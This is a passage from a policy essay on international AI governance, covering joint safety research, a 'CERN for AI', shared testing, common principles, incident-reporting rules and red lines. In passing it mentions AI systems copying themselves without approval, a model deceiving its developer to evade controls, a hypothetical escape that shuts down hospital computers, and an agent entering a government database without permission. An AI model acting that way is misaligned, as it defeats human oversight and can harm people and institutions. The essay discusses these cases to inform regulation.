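China was not a member, so the network's experience does not show whether rival countries can measure AI together. In February 2025, Chinese institutions presented their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

### Scientists who agree before their governments do

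Chinese and Western researchers have found it easier to meet as individuals. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of leading American developers and scientists from Chinese universities, met in Singapore to decide what safety research is most needed. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published the following month, covers how to assess risks, how to build systems that behave as intended, and how to monitor and stop them after release. The participants also looked for research that competitors would benefit from sharing, just as rival aircraft makers all benefit from learning why an aeroplane crashed.

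The participants in Singapore agreed on which questions to research. None of them had to accept a limit on what their company or country could build, which helps explain why so many could agree.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, have gone further. They bring together a smaller group of senior scientists, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed red lines. They said, for example, that no AI system should help people make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September they called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked governments to set red lines that others could verify, and to require developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them.

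The Pugwash conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together from 1957, are a precedent for hoping that such meetings matter. Officials later used ideas and contacts from the conferences in arms control, but only once their governments wanted a deal. The dialogues have shown that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on fairly specific prohibitions, but not that either government will adopt one. The incident channel between the United States and China came out of trade consultations rather than these dialogues. Bengio also helped to write the Singapore Consensus, so it too is weaker evidence of agreement among scientists in general than the number of documents might suggest.

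### A CERN for AI

The most ambitious form of joint science would be a shared laboratory. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest particle accelerators alone. "CERN for AI" has since become a label for very different plans:

- a laboratory for safety research that studies other people's models;
- a public developer that builds its own models, usually to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese companies;
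- a single project with a treaty-backed monopoly on the most advanced AI, like Miotti's proposed consortium.

Chatham House makes a cautious case for the safety laboratory. The laboratory could produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as public tests, auditing tools and data for finding harmful bias, and it could give researchers a career outside industry. It might also negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single company can do. CERN's constitution is also attractive because each member state has one vote in the council and most decisions need only a simple majority, so no single member can block them.

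The essay also identifies difficulties beyond the risk of leaks and the distance from frontier developers. The laboratory would depend on companies for information about the best models, and those companies could gain too much influence over it. Particle physics also offers few lessons about harms that appear only when a school or a police force starts to use a system.

Costs depend mostly on whether the laboratory trains models. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" and compared the plan to CERN, whose yearly budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs. Carrying out 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take 23,000 H100 chips. At about $31,000 each, they would cost around $720 million, not including buildings, power or staff. A safety laboratory could do useful work on open models with far fewer chips. Installing chips is also quicker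 than building an accelerator, since CERN's largest took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade.

Supporters of binding rules object that a joint laboratory adds capability without enforcement. If governments build a new developer and leave the existing ones alone, they add another competitor, probably one a few generations behind. This is a convincing objection to the public developer as a safety measure, though not as industrial policy. It is less convincing against the safety laboratory, because inspectors will need methods that somebody has to invent. The single project depends heavily on the treaty around it, because without inspectors to stop everyone else, it would become another public developer.

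### What rivals will share

American officials faced a similar choice over the electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. In 1962 they described the general idea in public, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt it. But in the 1990s they declined to help China with the technology itself, because they feared that doing so would reveal too much about American warheads.

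Much AI safety research can be divided in the same way:

| Subject | Rivals can probably share | They will probably keep |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | What to measure, how to score it, results on open models | Questions about making pathogens, results on unreleased models |
| Incidents | What an agent did and how people stopped it | Records that expose an unrepaired flaw |
| Monitoring agents | General methods and known failures | Details that would help someone evade a particular monitor |
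| Verification | Seals, cryptographic checks, inspection exercises | Chip designs and the work of military data centres |
| Training | Evidence that a method produces misaligned goals | Model weights and methods that improve performance |

Some research does not fit this division. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models less likely to produce abuse and much easier to sell. A method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably would be as useful to an army as to a safety institute. Verification is the best place for rivals to start, since neither side gains much by keeping a good inspection method to itself, and both would have to trust the method before relying on it.

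### Separating facts from interests

It will be hard to tell whether the Scientific Panel changes governments' views. If governments talk more about safety in New York in May 2027 than they did in Geneva, either the panel's reports or the incidents of 2026 could be the reason.

A better test would be for willing governments to write down, before the panel publishes its next annual report, which finding would lead each of them to accept a particular measure, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours. Suppose Brazil named evidence of AI agents crossing borders undetected, and the panel then found it. Shared science would deserve much of the credit if Brazil and others in its position accepted the duty, but if most of them raised new objections, disagreement over the facts was never the main obstacle.

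The United States and China could run a smaller trial without exchanging secrets. An institute in each country would test the same downloadable model for its ability to attack computer networks, and the two would compare scores. The first results would probably differ, as they did when three institutes from friendly countries tested Llama. If the teams traced the gap to their methods and closed it, their governments would have a test that both trusted. Even with the same score, the governments might disagree about whether to release the model, because more testing cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

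## Can common principles respect national differences?

How much risk is acceptable depends partly on a country's laws, values and wealth, which a shared test doesn't change. Governments have tried to bridge these differences with common principles. Supporters think the principles provide a basis for later rules. Critics think so many governments can sign up to them only because each interprets them differently. A fair check is whether two governments that accepted the same principle would reach the same decision about the same AI system.

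### What governments have signed

| Text | Who accepted it | Main emphasis | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019, revised 2024 | 47 adherents by 2024, mostly wealthy democracies | Human rights, democratic values, transparency, safety, accountability | None |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | All 193 members; the United States was not one at the time | Human rights, dignity, environment, cultural diversity | None, though members report on progress |
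| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 governments and the EU | Risks of frontier AI, shared science | None |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation, democratic values | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU has ratified | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Binding, once in force |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | Openness, inclusion, sustainability | None |
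| BRICS leaders' statement, 2025 | BRICS members, including Brazil, China, India and Russia | Sovereignty, development, a central role for the UN | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Access, skills, growth | None |

The wording of the summit texts has reflected who signed them. At Bletchley, governments promised to identify safety risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* (2024). The United States and China both signed, accepting a clause that recognised that national approaches might differ.

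Six months later, in Seoul, fewer leaders signed a more political text. They called for cooperation to promote "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", according to the version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, records that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day. China is not among the countries listed in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

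At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the joint statement, and the United States and Britain refused. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that their reasons were very different. Britain wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security. The United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. A redraft that satisfied one of them could easily have been less acceptable to the other.

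A year later, both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsements when the text appeared. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92, including Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and China and the United States. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said such wide support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

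The wording gives her some support. The short declaration uses "voluntary" ten times but never mentions "safety" or "human rights". It also omits "inclusive" and "diversity", which had reportedly bothered Washington in Paris. But both powers also signed at Bletchley, where the subject was catastrophic risk, so wide support doesn't prove that a text is empty. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reads the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing new governing bodies. That explanation seems better, and it limits what the next declaration can contain.

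### The same word in two capitals

In 2019 China and Russia joined the other G20 leaders in welcoming principles that called for respect for human rights and democratic values. In 2021 UNESCO's members, including China, agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The EU's AI Act forbids police from using live facial recognition in places such as railway stations in most cases, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child. Chinese rules allow face-recognition cameras in public places where public security requires them. A Chinese official would say that these cameras protect passengers and are not mass surveillance, and the UNESCO text does not settle whether that is right.

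The disagreement was also visible in Geneva in July 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!, a group of states that promotes capacity-building, as the Group of 77 and China do, left human rights out of its statement. Many of these governments would answer that development is a human right. On that view, a clinic without AI tools is a human rights problem, whereas on the European view the problem is more likely to be a clinic that uses a biased tool.

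International AI documents use "democratic" in different senses. The OECD's "democratic values" are political freedoms and fair institutions. The New Delhi Declaration takes note of a separate, voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. In the charter, "democratic" means that many countries can obtain the technology, so an authoritarian government can readily support it.

The participants in New Delhi promised to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". For the BRICS leaders, sovereignty mostly means that each country makes its own rules. Kratsios used the word differently in New Delhi, offering American chips and models as a way for "independent partners" to reach strategic autonomy. A government could therefore cite sovereignty as a reason to buy that package or to refuse it. Brookings argues that most countries cannot achieve complete independence and recommends that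 they buy from several suppliers.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and China's rules for generative AI also require content to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese regulator would treat a chatbot's accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as a security failure, but a French regulator would not. Both would treat instructions for making a nerve agent as one.

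These examples suggest that countries that agree on the wording of a principle also make the same decisions under it when the harm is physical, but not when the harm depends on the proper relation between a government and its citizens.

### Counting principles

Researchers have tried to measure agreement by counting the ethical principles that appear in AI guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), read 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Fjeld and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), studied 36 prominent documents and found eight common themes, including fairness, accountability and safety, but only 23 of the documents referred to human rights. In a 2023 review of 200 guidelines, Corrêa and colleagues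 also found that transparency was the most common principle, appearing in more than four fifths of them.

The results are consistent, but they measure vocabulary. A coder puts a company's promise to tell customers they are talking to a machine in the same category as a law that lets regulators read the source code. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena themselves reported that the documents differed on what each principle means, why it matters and how to apply it. Most of the guidelines also came from Europe and North America, and later drafters had usually read the earlier ones. The studies are therefore decent evidence of a common language for talking about AI, but poor evidence that China, Kenya and France would apply it the same way.

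In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building as their top priority, while most other groups ranked safety first. IT-Online reports that transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, and that more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, included a request for the process to continue.

The theme rankings are weak evidence of a clash between poor countries that want growth and activists who want caution. The submission by CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, shows that respondents could tick up to four of the form's seven themes. If a theme's rank reflects the number of ticks, a government that ticked capacity-building could also have ticked safety. The themes also overlap. CCIA did not tick human rights, but proposed that the Dialogue discuss human rights under AI safety.

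Statements from individual governments support this. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, report that Pakistan backed calls to pace frontier AI in September but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention on AI, and South Korea's wanted a global hub so that nobody misses out on the basic benefits. Research ICT Africa (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty*, welcomed the summit's treatment of AI as a path to development, "not just a tool for safety and risk mitigation". These governments and researchers don't reject safety rules but expect something in return, which is much easier to bargain over than a dispute about surveillance.

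### Children and autonomous weapons

In 2026, governments came closest to agreement on protecting children. In June the G7 leaders called for systems suited to the user's age, such as chatbots that adapt their language to children, and for joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In Geneva, Guterres proposed his child safety pledge and said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The NYU Center on International Cooperation notes that child protection stood out among the themes in the co-chairs' summary.

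Governments that protect children from AI are extending rules they already have. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and sexual images of children are a crime almost everywhere. In the United States, President Trump signed a law in 2025 against publishing intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. Armies have no need for chatbots that manipulate children, and developers can protect children without slowing their research. Each country can also enforce the rules with its own police and courts.

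Even so, governments that agree on abuse images can disagree about what else harms a child. Russia treats positive information about homosexuality as harmful to minors, while many European schools teach it. A strict age limit may also require adults to show identification before using a chatbot, which gives a government or company a record of who asked what. In World Vision's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), child-rights groups asked governments to move from commitments to safeguards and regulation, and governments will disagree over the details of these.

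Governments have had much more trouble agreeing on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Global Dialogue is not permitted to discuss them. In Paris, governments considered a separate statement on restricting fully autonomous military systems, but the United States and Britain declined to sign that as well, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. In Geneva, Guterres renewed his call for controls on these weapons.

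Most governments want a rule on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Support is lacking among states that expect to fight with these weapons. A state that gives them up is at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and a rival could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one with a software update that satellites could not detect. The long-running talks in Geneva also require consensus, so one military power can block them.

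Countries can also avoid the limits of a common principle by defining its terms narrowly. China has said it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but its proposed definition of an unacceptable weapon requires, among other things, that humans have no way to stop it once it has started and that it evolve by learning on its own. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so China could truthfully say it had backed a ban while nearly every real system stayed legal.

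### Five ways to leave room

Treaty drafters have long had methods for combining a common rule with national freedom.

*Minimum standards* are requirements that every country must meet and may exceed. They suit harms that everyone recognises. Their usual weakness is that they are only as strict as the least willing government will accept.

*Mutual recognition* lets countries keep different rules but accept each other's checks. The United States and the EU, for example, rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, so a plant in Ireland doesn't need to be inspected by both. Similarly, Canada could accept an AI test by Singapore's institute. Countries must trust each other's regulators for this to work, and developers will look for the most lenient one.

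Under *differentiated duties*, some members must do more than others. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. For AI, duties could depend on the size of a developer's models, which is a simpler criterion than national income. A country such as Barbados would then have almost no duties unless a frontier developer moved there.

*Opt-outs* let a state join a treaty without accepting every part of it. They bring in hesitant states but sometimes undermine the treaty's purpose. Dozens of countries joined the UN convention on discrimination against women with reservations, some of which applied to its core duties.

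*Regional versions* let neighbouring countries write their own text within a global framework. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy concentrates on development and African languages, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary guide for companies the same year. Both fit their regions better than a global text would, but a developer that sells in both regions has two more documents to follow.

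The Council of Europe's convention shows how opt-outs work in an AI treaty. It covers public authorities fully, but for private companies each party chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three such choices so far. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures, which its declaration does not specify. The treaty could therefore lead to three different results if a recruitment company used biased software in Oslo, Munich and Kyiv. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover defence.

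These concessions helped to attract signatures from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, none of which belongs to the Council of Europe. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, but no one else had done so by late October. Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, explains that the convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so four more parties must ratify, including three that are. Parliaments are often slow to ratify treaties, so a two-year wait is not a failure. But the only global AI treaty meant to be binding is still not in force, even with its generous exceptions.

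### Incident reporting as a worked example

Reporting serious incidents is a good subject on which to try these methods, because several governments already require it and nearly all say they want to learn from accidents. The main rules differ as follows:

| | Who reports? | What is an incident? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
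| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same | 72 hours |
| EU, for the most capable general-purpose models | Their providers, usually above 10²⁵ operations | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; a voluntary code specifies 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
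| China, since November 2025 | Any network operator | Cybersecurity incidents above a set size, such as a leak of more than a million people's data | Usually 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

China's rule covers cybersecurity in general, so it applies to an AI accident only if a network or its data is harmed. California's law leaves out many accidents in which nobody is hurt. Only a quite extreme incident would fall under all four laws, such as a frontier model escaping its developer's control and shutting down a large hospital's computers, causing patients to die. The longest reporting deadline is California's 15 days. A common minimum that required only what all four laws already require would therefore cover very few incidents, allow 15 days to report them and change nothing.

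A more useful floor would ask each government to move a little:

1. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations reports any incident in which the model contributed to a death, a serious injury or a serious disruption of an essential service.
2. It sends its own government a short notice within 72 hours of learning of the incident and a full report within 15 days.
3. That government passes the notice to every country where the incident did harm, within another 24 hours.
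4. Developers may withhold details that would expose an unrepaired flaw.
5. Every country may set shorter deadlines, cover smaller models and add other kinds of incident.

The last clause allows for national differences. The EU can keep its reports on fundamental rights, and China can keep its four-hour deadline, without other countries having to adopt either rule. The second clause would shorten California's usual deadline and most of those in the European code. The third would be the hardest to accept, because none of the four laws requires a government to warn other countries, and officials in Beijing and Washington both treat such reports as sensitive. California and New York could not agree to it themselves, since American states can't make treaties. The channel that the United States and China have promised each other would carry similar warnings, but only between those two countries.

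In 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. As far as is publicly known, it injured nobody and disrupted no service, so the draft would not cover one of the clearest cross-border incidents so far. Adding "or entered someone else's computer system without permission" to the first clause would fix this. The new wording would be stricter than California's definition but easy to defend, since most countries already punish people who do the same thing.

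A shared vocabulary would help with the drafting. The OECD distinguishes an "AI incident", which has caused harm, from an "AI hazard", which could plausibly cause it. In its submission before the Geneva dialogue, the OECD (2026) offered its definitions and incident data as common ground. Governments could begin by sharing reports of incidents, and add hazards once they trusted each other with the reports. Companies already answer questions about incidents in their Hiroshima reports, but nobody checks the answers.

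### A few red lines

If countries interpret broad principles differently, a short list of forbidden acts may work better. Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's opening week. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations asked governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. The call left governments to choose the red lines, though its organisers suggested some, such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission.

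The argument for common red lines is that governments can accept the same prohibition for different reasons, without sharing a theory of rights. The United States may fear terrorists with an engineered virus, and China may fear disorder, but both can forbid a model that helps people make such a virus. Presidents Biden and Xi set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Guterres included red lines among his four priorities in Geneva, according to IISD (2026), an environmental research institute that reports on UN meetings.

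Critics call red lines vague, and some are. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that the civil-society groups in Geneva wanted to ban mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal-force applications and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Every advertisement is somewhat manipulative, so a ban on manipulative design means little without a definition. The EU's ban on social scoring is enforceable because it defines the practice, though much more narrowly than the term suggests. It forbids scoring people on their behaviour or character if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A city could not refuse someone a flat because of a quarrel on social media, but a bank may still refuse a loan to a person who never repays.

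The strength of the other common objection, that nobody could enforce a red line, depends on what the line forbids. Police can investigate a person who uses AI to make abuse images, and a court can fine a company for unlawfully scoring people. A ban on building a model with a certain ability is harder to enforce, because the model may never leave its developer's computers. Such a ban needs a measurable threshold and the inspections that supporters of a treaty propose. For abilities such as self-copying, researchers would first have to agree on a test.

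A subtler risk is that companies and governments may treat anything that isn't banned as approved. Legislators can reduce this risk by keeping their ordinary rules alongside the bans, as the EU does. It is still a reason to choose the bans carefully and keep the list short, since a long list would bring back all the disputes over surveillance and speech.

By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the call's deadline, governments had not agreed on any such list. The call's supporters can fairly say that 15 months was always too short for an enforceable agreement. The delay is more worrying for the easiest item, AI help with biological weapons, because almost all governments already forbid these weapons by treaty. If they can't produce even a joint statement against such help, something other than vagueness is holding them back.

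### Thirty cases and one definition

Regulators could find out how much their governments agree by having officials judge the same cases. Brazil, China, France, Kenya and the United States might each receive thirty short descriptions of AI systems and accidents, and a definition they had all accepted. Officials from each country would independently mark which cases met the definition. If they agreed on 27 of the 30, the definition would be ready to use in a common minimum standard. If they disagreed about police cameras and political chatbots, drafters would know to leave those systems to national law.

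The exercise would cost little, and it would test the claim that governments agree more easily on physical harm than on citizens' rights. It would not show whether they act on their answers, so each government could also name one domestic system that a proposed principle or red line would require it to change, and report a year later whether it had done so. A government that found nothing to change might already be complying, so outsiders such as journalists or the Scientific Panel would also need to check its response.
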